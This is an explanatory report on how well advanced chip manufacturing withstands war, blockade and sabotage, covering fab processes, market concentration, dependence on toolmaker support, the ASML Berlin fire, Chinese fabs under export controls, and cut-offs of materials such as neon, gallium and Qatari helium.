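# How advanced chip manufacturing withstands war, blockade and sabotage

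## How are advanced chips made, and where?

A computer chip is a set of electronic circuits that a factory, called a fab, builds up in layers on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer. Logic chips do calculations and memory chips hold data. The processors that train and run the largest AI systems combine both kinds in a single package. Very few companies can make the logic chips for these processors. Most firms that design the processors own no fab and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is by far the largest foundry. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, an island that China claims as a province and that gets its fuel and many of its materials by sea. How well chip production would withstand war, blockade or sabotage depends on the steps involved and where each one takes place.

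The industry names its manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), with 7 nm followed by 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. The number once gave the size of the gate in a transistor, the tiny switch from which engineers build all logic. It is now only a loose name for a generation of technology, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). A smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area.

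### From blank wafer to finished module

An AI processor starts as a bare wafer. One machine lays a thin film of insulating or conducting material on it (deposition), and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects ultraviolet light onto the wafer in the pattern of a photomask, the master plate for that layer. A solvent washes away the exposed resist, and gases or liquids remove material that the remaining resist does not protect (etching). Another machine fires small amounts of boron or arsenic ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Inspection machines check for stray particles and for misalignment between layers. The cycle repeats hundreds of times with different chemicals, and a similar cycle adds the metal wiring between transistors. Varas and colleagues put the whole sequence at 400 to 1,400 steps, depending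 on the product, with as many as 300 different inputs and more than 50 classes of equipment.

To make the finest patterns, a fab needs EUV lithography, which prints them with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines. According to *The chip landscape*, the OECD's survey of the world's fabs, no fab can build a process of 5 nm or smaller without EUV, and the AI processors in data centres are made with 3, 4 and 5 nm processes.

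Cycle time, the time a wafer spends in the fab, averages about 12 weeks across the industry and is 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to Varas and colleagues.

Each wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to process, so a fab holds many unfinished wafers at once. In steady operation, the number of partly finished wafers, called work in process, equals the rate at which wafers enter the fab multiplied by the cycle time. The OECD puts the average capacity of a fab for logic below 20 nm at 72,000 wafers a month, measured in eight-inch equivalents. Modern fabs use twelve-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the actual number is closer to 32,000. The average fab therefore holds between 100,000 and 150,000 partly finished wafers on any given day.

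Yield is the share of chips on a finished wafer that work, and a high yield is harder to reach with large chips. A wafer holds about a hundred large processors or hundreds of thousands of very simple chips, so a speck that ruins one chip wastes about 1% of a wafer of processors but almost none of a wafer of simple chips. To keep specks out, fabs make chips in cleanrooms. A cubic metre of ordinary city air contains some 35 million particles of half a micron or more, and none of that size are allowed in a fab's cleanroom.

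Electrical probes test the chips while they are still on the wafer, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and the working chips are then combined with memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the logic chip and feeds it data quickly. It is made in different fabs, and a logic fab could not easily take over the work. Of the 79 fabs in the OECD's data that can make ordinary memory, more than 88% make nothing else. But memory and logic production have recently begun to overlap. The newest generation of HBM, HBM4, is stacked on a logic chip, and Samsung has started making that base chip at 4 nm, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis for the market research firm IDC.

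Advanced packaging joins the logic chip to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), machines set them side by side on a layer with very fine wiring, then mount the assembly on a substrate, the small board that connects the package to the rest of the computer. Final tests follow. Older packaging, which mostly encases a single chip in resin, is simpler and cheaper. Advanced packaging has itself become large-scale manufacturing. Zeng reports that TSMC raised its monthly targets to 125,000 wafers for CoWoS and 165,000 for the 3 nm process.

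### The firms and places behind each stage

Three of these stages have very few suppliers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on the supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) puts ASML's share of the market for EUV machines at 100% and TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90%. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the whole HBM market, and the largest of them holds about 57%. Akimitsu compares these markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 equal firms, and advanced packaging scores 8,100, equivalent to about 1.2. The packaging figure needs some caution because it concerns CoWoS, TSMC's own technique, and may leave out rival methods at Intel and Samsung.

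The share of the world's advanced logic capacity located in Taiwan depends on which processes are counted. The Taipei research firm TrendForce, in figures reported in I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*, put it at nearly 80% in 2023 for 7 nm and newer, the processes it assigns to the EUV generation. For 16 nm and newer, Taiwan had 68%, the United States 12%, South Korea 11% and China 8%. The OECD sets its cutoff at 20 nm. In September 2025 it counted capacity of 1.55 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Multiplying the 48 fabs it lists in this category by their average size gives a world total of roughly 3.5 million, which would make Taiwan's share about 45%. Intel's plants probably explain much of the higher American share, since the OECD counts firms that make their own chips as well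 as foundries.

Ordinary packaging and testing are more spread out. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) finds that China and Taiwan together host nearly 60% of packaging and test capacity of all kinds. The largest specialist is Taiwan's ASE (The Straits Times, *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure*, 2026).

| Stage | Main firms | Newest share | Source |
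|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% ASML, July 2026 | Akimitsu |
| Logic, 7 nm and newer | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Nearly 80% of capacity in Taiwan, 2023 | I-Connect007 |
| Logic, below 20 nm | The same, with SMIC (China) | About 45% of capacity in Taiwan, September 2025 (calculated) | OECD |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | About 57% for the largest firm, 2025 | Akimitsu |
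| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | 90% TSMC, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| All packaging and testing | ASE and many others | Nearly 60% of capacity in China and Taiwan, 2024 report | Varadarajan and colleagues |

### Does Taiwan make "over 90%" of advanced chips?

None of the logic figures in the table is close to the familiar claim that Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. That number comes from Varas and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that all manufacturing capacity below 10 nm was in Taiwan (92%) and South Korea (8%). The data are for 2019, as Statista's *Global semiconductor wafer fabrication capacity by type and location* confirms. They cover only logic chips and measure how many wafers the fabs could process, rather than chips sold. Processes below 10 nm made up 2% of world chip capacity that year, so a few new production lines could change the split substantially.

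The split had changed by 2022. Using the same 10 nm threshold, Varadarajan and colleagues found 69% in Taiwan, 31% in South Korea and none in the United States. The American figure is zero partly because of how processes are labelled. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* explains that Intel had renamed its improved 10 nm process "Intel 7". Varadarajan and colleagues still classed it as 10 nm, which put it in the 10 to 22 nm class, where the United States held 28%.

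The old figure is still in use, although its data are out of date. Akimitsu's paper of August 2026 lists 92% for Taiwan in a table of "2025 market figures", but the source it cites for the number dates from 2021. Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) attributes the country's share to one company, crediting TSMC alone with more than 90% without giving a year or a range of processes. An AFP report published in September by Khaleej Times, *Taiwan chip industry sees revenue soaring 40% in 2026 despite headwinds* (2026), says Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, also without defining them. Definitions differ even within the industry. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a summary of the second study, reserves "leading-edge" for 5 nm and smaller and uses "advanced" for anything below 10 nm, while the OECD's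 "advanced" category starts at 20 nm.

Taiwan has roughly 70 to 80% of the world's capacity for logic chips at 7 nm and newer, based on counts that are three to four years old. The estimates are 69% for 2022 and nearly 80% for 2023, and the difference is more likely due to different counting methods than to a year's growth. Both sets of analysts expect Taiwan's share to fall. TrendForce forecasts 60% by 2027 for 16 nm and newer, while Varadarajan and colleagues forecast 47% by 2032 for processes below 10 nm, with 28% in the United States.

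Evidence from 2026 does not settle whether the decline has begun. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), so the newest generation no longer comes only from Taiwan. But being first to market is weak evidence of volume. TSMC's 2 nm process went from 3% to 8% of its wafer revenue between the second and third quarters, and all its processes from 7 nm down brought in 79%, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports. The "over 90%" figure may well hold for AI processors alone, since capacity counts also include chips for phones and laptops, but nobody quoted above defines it that way or offers data to support it.

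### Firm, country and site

People also often use TSMC's share of the foundry market as a proxy for Taiwan's. It reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) gives annual shares of 64.4% for 2024 and 69.9% for 2025. These are shares of revenue from both old and new processes, including revenue from TSMC's plants abroad. Zeng, whose wider definition of the industry includes companies that manufacture their own designs, expects TSMC's share to be only 44% in 2026.

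*Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a book by Taiwan's representative to Singapore, puts Taiwan's total share of the foundry market at over 78%. The other Taiwanese foundries in TrendForce's tables, UMC, VIS and PSMC, held about 3.9%, 0.8% and 0.8% in the most recent quarters listed for each. Adding TSMC's 72.5% brings the total to almost exactly 78%. Tung's figure therefore appears to add up market share by company ownership, so it would count TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan as Taiwanese.

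Taiwan's 1.55 million wafers a month below 20 nm would fill about 21 fabs of the OECD's average size. That is few buildings for such a large share of the world's output, but a fire in one would leave the others running.

Concentration by site and concentration by firm expose chip production to different shocks. A blockade of Taiwan would affect every plant on the island, whoever owns it. A Taiwanese company's overseas plants would be outside the blockade, though they might run short of parts and expert help. A failure inside a company can affect its plants in every country. ASML is an example of extreme concentration by firm but much less by site, since the machines it has already delivered are in fabs on several continents. Plants in one place can also depend on plants in another. South Korea's memory plants could run normally through a blockade of Taiwan and still have nowhere to send much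 of their HBM, if the packaging lines that mount it are on the island. Both of the new TSMC packaging plants that Varadarajan and colleagues list for 2020 to 2023 are there.

### What resilience means for a chip plant

Resilience here means the ability to keep producing through a shock and to recover lost output afterwards. Its four parts are stocks, substitution, spare capacity and repair. Varadarajan and colleagues define resilience roughly as a wider geographic spread of the supply chain. Spread helps, and it is the aim of much current spending, including the US$265 billion that TSMC is investing in Arizona. But that definition is too narrow to show whether a fab in one country could keep working without chemicals from another, or how soon a damaged fab would restart.

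Stocks of finished chips, raw materials or fuel help only until they run out. Substitution, which means using another input, supplier or fab, is slow in advanced logic. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's data that make chips below 20 nm, 96% make only that kind of chip, and plants for older chips lack the equipment to make them. A customer also can't simply send the same design to another foundry, because the design uses circuit blocks made for one particular process. Varas and colleagues estimate that developing a new top-end smartphone processor could well cost more than $1 billion. Adapting an existing design costs less but still takes engineers and time.

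There is currently almost no spare capacity. TSMC's 3 and 5 nm lines ran full in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and Zeng had already reported sustained full use of the 3 nm lines in March. An advanced fab costs up to $20 billion, so unused capacity is expensive and owners have a strong incentive to keep their lines full. Repair involves restoring machines, power and staff, and then requalification, which is the testing and adjustment machines need after a stoppage before they make good chips again.

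The usual measure of a stock is its days of cover:

days of cover = stock ÷ (daily use − remaining daily inflow)

Suppose a fab holds 600 tonnes of a chemical and uses 20 tonnes a day. If deliveries stop, the stock lasts 30 days. If half the usual amount still arrives, the stock shrinks by 10 tonnes a day and lasts 60 days. If 18 tonnes a day arrive, it lasts 300 days. An estimate of how long a fab could hold out therefore depends heavily on how many deliveries are assumed to get through, and it means little unless its author states that assumption.

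The formula also assumes that daily use is fixed, but a fab's managers can change it. Suppose the cycle time is 120 days and every wafer uses a chemical at a steady rate throughout. If the fab has 30 days of cover and carries on as normal, it finishes only the wafers within 30 days of completion, about a quarter of those in process. If managers stop starting new wafers and reserve the chemical for those nearest completion, the same stock is enough to finish about 70%. These shares can differ in practice, because a fab may need a given material mostly at the start or mostly at the end of the process.

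## What does a fab need from its toolmakers after installation?

A fab's machines need maintenance for as long as they run. Parts wear out, settings drift, and the software that keeps a process steady needs updates. The fab's own technicians do some of this work. The toolmakers do the rest, with engineers and spare parts that they keep near their customers. If a fab lost that support, its machines would keep running at first and then fail one by one. How quickly they failed would depend on how long the parts last, how many spares the fab could get, and which repairs its staff could do alone.

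### Why an EUV machine needs its maker

An EUV machine fires a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin, turning each one into plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors instead of lenses. Tin slowly dirties the collector, the mirror that sits close to the plasma and gathers the light, so engineers have to clean or replace it from time to time. The laser, the vacuum pumps and the clamps that hold each wafer flat also age.

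Calibration matters as much as wear, because an EUV machine in good mechanical order can still print unusable wafers. Each layer of a chip has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres. At that scale, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree may have serious effects, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report. Measuring machines check where the patterns have landed on the wafer, and software then corrects the settings for each exposure. ASML says its lithography machines could not make today's smallest chips without this software.

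ASML has about 10,000 customer support staff, nearly a quarter of its workforce, who provide support around the clock. ASML says that people with the right expertise are scarce and usually can't be hired from other industries, so it trains its own, and the training takes longer as the machines become more complex. But fabs don't depend on ASML entirely, and the company lists as a business risk that customers could do more of the servicing themselves or find other firms to do it.

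ASML took in €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales. ASML (2026) reported €2.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and €2.8 billion for the second. In an interview transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), its finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave €3.3 billion for the third and forecast €3.7 billion for the fourth. That would bring the 2026 total to about €12.3 billion, 50% more than in 2025.

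These sums overstate what fabs spend on keeping machines running, because they include upgrades that make machines faster. Dassen named upgrades as the main reason the third quarter beat ASML's forecast. In a crisis, a fab could go without upgrades and keep its present speed, but it would lose output without repairs. Upgrades are also one of the few quick ways to add capacity at fabs elsewhere, since they need no new building. ASML's current standard model, the NXE:3800E, exposes 220 wafers an hour at its full rating, 37% more than the model before it. ASML brought machines already in customers' fabs up to that rating. Nilesh Jasani, an investor writing in Asia Times, says the latest step, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, needs only a software key. Control of the software also raises the question of whether a toolmaker could disable a machine remotely.

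### How many EUV machines there are, and how often they run

ASML mainly reports yearly sales of its EUV machines, which were 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, and it expects to ship about 65 in 2026. The total in use is well above the 92 sold in 2024 and 2025, because the first EUV machine for high-volume production shipped in 2018. Few are likely to have been retired, since about 95% of all the lithography machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

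Availability is the share of time that a machine is ready to work. The best recent figures are for high-NA EUV, a new type of machine whose optics gather light from a wider angle to print finer patterns. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* that these machines were available 84% of the time in July 2026. ASML's target is 90% for the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term. Going from 84% to 93% would cut a machine's downtime from about 27 hours a week to about 12.

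Only ten high-NA machines were running, at four customers, and we can learn little from them about Taiwan's present output. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says in *ASML Holding NV* that TSMC plans to use high-NA in volume production around 2030. Until then, TSMC's leading-edge chips depend on standard EUV machines. These are probably more reliable, since van Gerven says ASML is applying its experience of maintaining them to the high-NA machines. The 93% goal is a rough guide to what a mature machine achieves.

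All these figures describe machines with full support from ASML, with engineers and parts at hand. Even so, the 84% figure for a new machine under close care suggests that stoppages are frequent. The figures do not show how many stoppages a fab's own staff could fix. If most are minor, a fab might keep its EUV machines running for a long time without help. But if even a small share need a part or skill that only ASML has, the number of working machines would fall steadily.

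### Etching, deposition and inspection machines

Most of the machines in a fab come from other companies. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make machines for deposition and etching. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection and measurement.

In etching, the reactive gas that removes material from the silicon also wears away the rings, plates and liners inside the chamber. In deposition, film builds up on the chamber walls as well as on the wafer, and flakes of it can break off and ruin chips. Technicians clean the chambers and change worn parts on a schedule, then run test wafers before production resumes. An inspection machine only examines the wafer, but if it is badly calibrated, the fab may go on making faulty wafers for some time before anyone notices.

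A fab has more options with etching and deposition machines than with EUV. It usually owns many of them, so losing one removes only a small part of its capacity, and more than one company sells them. But engineers tune each step to a particular model. Moving a step to a rival's machine means developing the settings again and requalifying the result, so switching is slow even when there are several suppliers.

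### How a shortage of spare parts would spread

Chamber parts wear at a fairly steady rate, so the days-of-cover formula works well for them. Complex modules break down less regularly. Suppose, for illustration, that a fab has 20 machines of one type, and a certain module in each lasts two years on average. The fab needs about ten replacements a year, so if deliveries stop when it has five spares, they will run out after about six months. If modules keep failing at random at the same rate, about 12 of the 20 machines will still be running a year after the spares run out.

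Technicians can take parts from broken machines to keep others running. This works well when the machines have failed for different reasons, but it doesn't help when they all lack the same module.

Repair can make spare parts last much longer. ASML reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, and it is doing more of the repair work close to its customers. If the fab in the example could get nine of every ten failed modules repaired nearby, it would lose only one a year, and five spares would last five years instead of six months. The 90% is an average over many kinds of parts, and some of the most complex ones probably have to go back to specialised plants overseas. Repair shops also need their own parts and test equipment. Still, the example shows that where parts are repaired can matter more than how many spares the fab keeps.

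### The suppliers behind ASML

ASML designs and assembles its machines but says it buys about 80% of the parts and materials. It has roughly 900 suppliers for its products, and many parts have only one source. ASML says EUV parts are so specialised that paying a second company to make them is often uneconomic.

The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's sole supplier of optics, including lenses, mirrors and collectors. Zeiss's capacity limits the number of lithography machines ASML can build. If Zeiss could not produce optics for a prolonged period, ASML says it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. ASML (2024) also lists a 24.9% stake in Zeiss's chip-optics holding company among its acquisitions. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the high-power laser that strikes the tin droplets.

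A stoppage at one of these suppliers would take a long time to reach the chip market. ASML would first use the optics or lasers it had in stock and finish the machines already under assembly. Deliveries would then fall. Fabs would still have all their existing machines, but they would lose the extra capacity they had expected from new ones. According to Heise's *Lithography systems*, chips from a new production line appear in shops more than a year after the lithography machine is delivered. Buyers would therefore see no shortfall in the chips they expected until more than a year after the first missed delivery.

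Zeiss makes the collector mirrors in ASML's lithography machines, which wear out with use. A long stoppage at Zeiss could therefore affect existing fabs once they used up their spares. ASML would then have to choose between using scarce parts to build new machines and using them to keep old ones running.

The delay gives companies time to respond, but it also slows recovery. After the supplier restarts, its parts still have to be assembled into machines, shipped and installed before they can increase chip output. ASML would also struggle to make up the lost machines. It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and hopes to do so again in 2028, but Fouquet says even that would not meet demand. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

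Trade restrictions can disrupt the same suppliers without any damage to a plant. In 2025 China restricted exports of certain rare earths, which ASML needs for magnets in its machines. ASML had begun preparing in early 2024 and reported no material effect on customers. China then suspended the restrictions for a year, so the preparations were tested only briefly.

### The fire at ASML's Berlin plant

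A fire at ASML's Berlin factory on the night of 2 January 2022 was a small example of a shock in the second tier. The factory, formerly the optics firm Berliner Glas, which ASML bought in 2020, makes wafer tables, clamps and other parts for lithography machines. In its first statement, ASML (2022) said that the fire had affected part of the factory, crews had put it out during the night and nobody was hurt, but that assessing the damage would take several days.

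By 7 January, the Berlin factory had restarted production of parts for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older technology that still prints most of the layers in a chip. ASML (2022) expected no effect on its DUV output for the year. Its inspection and measuring machines contain no parts from Berlin. But the fire had damaged part of the area that makes EUV wafer clamps, which hold the wafer in place during exposure, and ASML was still working out a recovery plan for that area. The company was also looking for ways to limit any effect on new EUV machines and the servicing of existing ones.

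The DUV stoppage therefore lasted no more than about five days, and the EUV disruption lasted longer. ZDNet's *Semiconductor supplier ASML launches recovery plan following factory fire* also reported that production resumed after several days of disruption from the fire, which matches ASML's account of the DUV parts.

Later that month Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told investors that the fire had caused "significant damage" in the clamp area, but he expected no effect on output in 2022 (Data Center Dynamics, *ASML CEO: Despite significant damage, Berlin fire won't impact 2022 output*, 2022). He credited staff in Berlin, at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven and at its plant in Connecticut.

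This was a forecast made in January, not a count of the year's deliveries, but ASML would have had little reason to make it if it expected a long gap in the supply of clamps. The fire shows that a company with a single source for a vital part can cope with a short, local stoppage when its other sites can help. It is a weak guide to anything larger because the fire lasted only a couple of hours, the rest of the site survived, and staff and goods could move freely between three countries.

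### Chinese fabs after October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government barred "US persons" from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. The term covers American companies as well as citizens and permanent residents, wherever they work. The rules applied to fabs making logic chips at roughly 14 to 16 nm and below, and to those making newer kinds of memory. According to press reports that month, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing engineers from Yangtze Memory (YMTC), a maker of flash memory in Wuhan. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which fabs the rules covered.

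YMTC kept producing after it lost the toolmakers' engineers, but the effect of that loss on its output is hard to isolate. In December 2022 the United States also put the company on its export blacklist, which restricted new equipment and parts as well as service. In 2023 the memory market slumped severely, which gave fabs around the world reasons to cut production.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, provides better evidence. In 2023, less than a year after the rules took effect, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made without EUV, by exposing the same layer three or four times on DUV machines. Jasani puts SMIC's 7 nm yield at 20 to 40%, compared with more than 80% at TSMC, and its cost per chip at about 50% above TSMC's. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because at those yields SMIC would need two to four times as many wafers for each working chip, which should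 raise the cost per chip by more than 50% unless its wafers are much cheaper. Repeated exposures can also explain much of the low yield, so the yield doesn't measure the effect of poor servicing.

Chinese fabs adapted partly by buying local machines. Asia Times puts the share of domestic equipment in Chinese fabs at about 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. It also reports that SMIC received a Chinese immersion DUV machine for testing in September 2025. Immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV machine, print finer detail by shining light through a thin layer of water.

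They also kept buying from abroad. China's share of ASML's sales fell from 36.1% in 2024 to 29.1% in 2025, and Dassen expects around 20% in 2026. Because ASML's total sales were growing fast, the value of its sales to China fell much less, from about €10.2 billion in 2024 to €9.5 billion in 2025, with about €9 billion expected in 2026. Many of these sales were for older types of chips that the strictest rules did not cover.

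The withdrawal was much milder than a complete loss of support. The ban applied to "US persons", so toolmakers' other staff could still service equipment made outside the United States unless another export rule prevented it. Fabs making older chips could still get new machines and parts. Still, the Chinese experience shows that skilled local engineers can keep advanced production going on DUV machines when foreign help becomes scarcer, and can even develop a new process.

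DUV machines are relatively easy to keep running because there are many of them, they have been in use for decades, and customers resell those they no longer need. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, still work. Even so, to keep them running, ASML has had to redesign electronic parts that nobody makes any more and recover knowledge it lost as engineers retired. It aims to support the model until at least 2035.

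No comparable test exists for EUV in China, because export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of the country since 2019. Chinese engineers have built a prototype EUV light source, but Jasani says it gives 100 to 150 watts, compared with more than 250 in ASML's machines, and has yet to produce a working chip. SMIC's success with DUV shows that a fab can work without EUV machines at a high cost, but it doesn't show how long TSMC could keep its EUV machines running without ASML's engineers and parts.

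## What happens when a critical material is cut off?

Besides spare parts, a fab needs a steady supply of gases, chemicals and metals. Some of these come mostly from a few companies or a single country. In the main cases since 2019 when one of those suppliers stopped, no large chipmaker has reported plants slowing down or closing within weeks, although analysts often predict this. The biggest test began in March 2026, when war cut off Qatar's helium, about a third of the world's supply.

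The harm from a cut-off depends partly on how many other suppliers there are and how much extra they can supply. It also depends on how long the material can be stored. Quartz and gallium keep indefinitely, while photoresist spoils after some months even in cold storage, and liquid helium boils away within weeks. Finally, it depends on whether the fab can qualify a substitute, which means running trial wafers with it until the yield is as good as before. The same gas from another company may need little more than purity tests, but a new photoresist can take many months to qualify because small changes in its chemistry alter the shape of the lines it prints.

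### Earlier cut-offs

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a licence for each shipment of certain materials to South Korea. They included photoresist for EUV lithography, of which Japanese companies made about 90%, and very pure hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning. The Korea Economic Research Institute, a business think tank, estimated that a 30% shortage of chip materials would cut South Korea's GDP by 2.2%. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to Korea fell almost to zero in August, yet Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing chips. They drew on stocks, and Korean chemical companies began to supply more hydrogen fluoride. Samsung also bought photoresist from a Japanese joint venture in Belgium. Japan approved its first photoresist licences within weeks, so the episode is little evidence of how a fab would cope with a long loss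 of photoresist.

Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV machines. Before 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped when Russia invaded. Analysts warned that fabs would have to cut output once their stocks ran out, and some prices rose several times over, but no large chipmaker reported losing output. Many had found other suppliers after prices jumped in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. After the 2022 invasion, gas companies in China and South Korea also raised production. By October 2022, SK Hynix was buying about 40% of its neon in South Korea.

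The mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. When Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, journalists warned of a possible worldwide chip shortage. Sibelco, one of the two mining companies there, restarted production about two weeks later. Companies hold stocks at every stage between the mine and the fab, so such a short stoppage was very unlikely to affect chip production.

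China's controls on gallium and germanium have lasted much longer. China produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium. It began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. Shortly before the ban, the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated that a total cut-off would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of GDP. Prices outside China more than doubled. But leading-edge logic chips are made of silicon and need very little of either metal, so the controls were unlikely to stop TSMC. Gallium matters more for radio and power chips. China suspended the ban from November 2025 until 27 November 2026, according to Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls*.

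The rare-earth controls that China suspended in 2025 have barely been tested. Powell reports in *Ever heard of Fluorspar?* that the suspension of the broadest rules now runs to 10 January 2027. Even so, in June 2026 China barred exports of rare earths and other goods with military uses to ten American firms (Sadden, 2026). Apart from the magnets in their machines, fabs use rare earths mainly in polishing powders, so a long cut-off would probably affect toolmakers first.

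Powell argues that fluorine gases and tungsten hexafluoride deserve more attention. Fabs use them up continuously to etch wafers, clean chambers and deposit metal, and China dominates their production. As China builds more fabs, less may be left for export even without a ban. His essay is an opinion piece, and no cut-off has yet tested the argument. A gradual fall in exports would at least give other countries time to build plants to make these gases.

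| Event | Share of supply affected | Forecast | Reported loss of chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese controls, 2019 | About 90% of advanced photoresist | 2.2% of South Korea's GDP, if materials fell 30% short | None |
| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade neon | Cuts once stocks ran out | None |
| Spruce Pine flood, 2024 | Most high-purity quartz | Worldwide shortage if the mines stayed shut | None |
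| Gallium and germanium, from 2023 | About 98% of new gallium | $3.4 billion of US GDP | None at leading-edge fabs |
| Rare earths, from 2025 | Most refined rare earths | No widely used figure for chips | None |
| Qatari helium, 2026 | About a third of world helium | Cuts within weeks or months | None by early November |

None of these forecasts gives a number of wafers or chips, so we can't measure exactly how wrong they were. The two precise ones are about GDP and assume a shortage that did not occur on that scale.

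Hutcheson (2026) found a similar result over a longer period in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*. He compared chip sales in the year after each of nine supply disasters with a five-year moving average. One of the disasters removed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. On average, sales afterwards were above trend by less than 1%. Higher prices can keep sales up when output falls, so the number of chips sold is a more useful measure, and it was half a percent above trend. But his moving average is centred on the month in question, which means it includes months after the disaster. A long slump would lower the benchmark as well as the sales, so the comparison could understate the slump.

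### What helium does in a fab

Helium conducts heat very well and does not react with other substances. During etching, machines blow it over the back of the wafer to carry away heat and keep the temperature even, as Chan explained in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* adds that technicians use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its atoms slip through gaps too small for other gases, and that it carries reactive chemicals to the wafer during deposition.

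Fabs have no practical substitute for helium. Neon could do some of the cooling, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* thinks it might cost 10,000 times as much. At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, 40 to 50% of the machines use helium in some way, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

Estimates of how much helium a wafer needs are less reliable. In Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*, Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics gives about 240 litres of liquid helium per wafer at 2 nm, up from 8 to 10 litres at 45 nm. The word "liquid" is almost certainly a mistake, though the rise may be real. A litre of liquid helium becomes about 750 litres of gas. At 240 litres of liquid per wafer, the 165,000 wafers a month that TSMC is aiming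 for at 3 nm would need some 350 million cubic metres of gas a year, nearly twice world production. If he meant litres of gas, those wafers would need about half a million cubic metres a year, which is plausible.

### The two attacks on Ras Laffan

Gas companies get helium as a by-product when they liquefy natural gas. Qatar produces its helium at Ras Laffan, an industrial complex whose exports have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with strikes around the Gulf that nearly stopped shipping through the strait.

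The state company QatarEnergy stopped production at Ras Laffan on 2 March, though published dates for the events there differ. Its own statement, quoted in S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026), is dated 2 March, and Qatar's defence ministry reported the drone attack that day. Tom's Hardware dates Iran's attack on the complex to 28 February, probably because it took the first day of the war for the day of the attack. It also reports that on 2 March QatarEnergy declared force majeure, which means that events beyond a company's control prevent it from meeting its contracts. Arab News' *QatarEnergy announces force majeure following Iran attacks* (2026) puts that declaration on 4 March.

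In a heavier attack on 18 March and early on 19 March, missiles damaged two of the liquefied natural gas (LNG) production lines. QatarEnergy expects repairs to take three to five years. According to LNG Industry's *QatarEnergy provides production update* (2026), the damage removes 309.54 million cubic feet of helium a year, about 14% of Qatar's exports.

The missile damage cut helium supply by about 8.8 million cubic metres a year, less than 5% of the world total. The shutdown and the closed strait caused a much larger loss, but the rest of Qatar's helium could return as soon as the undamaged lines were running and ships could pass. In October the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth still said the shortage would probably end at once if the strait opened, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'*.

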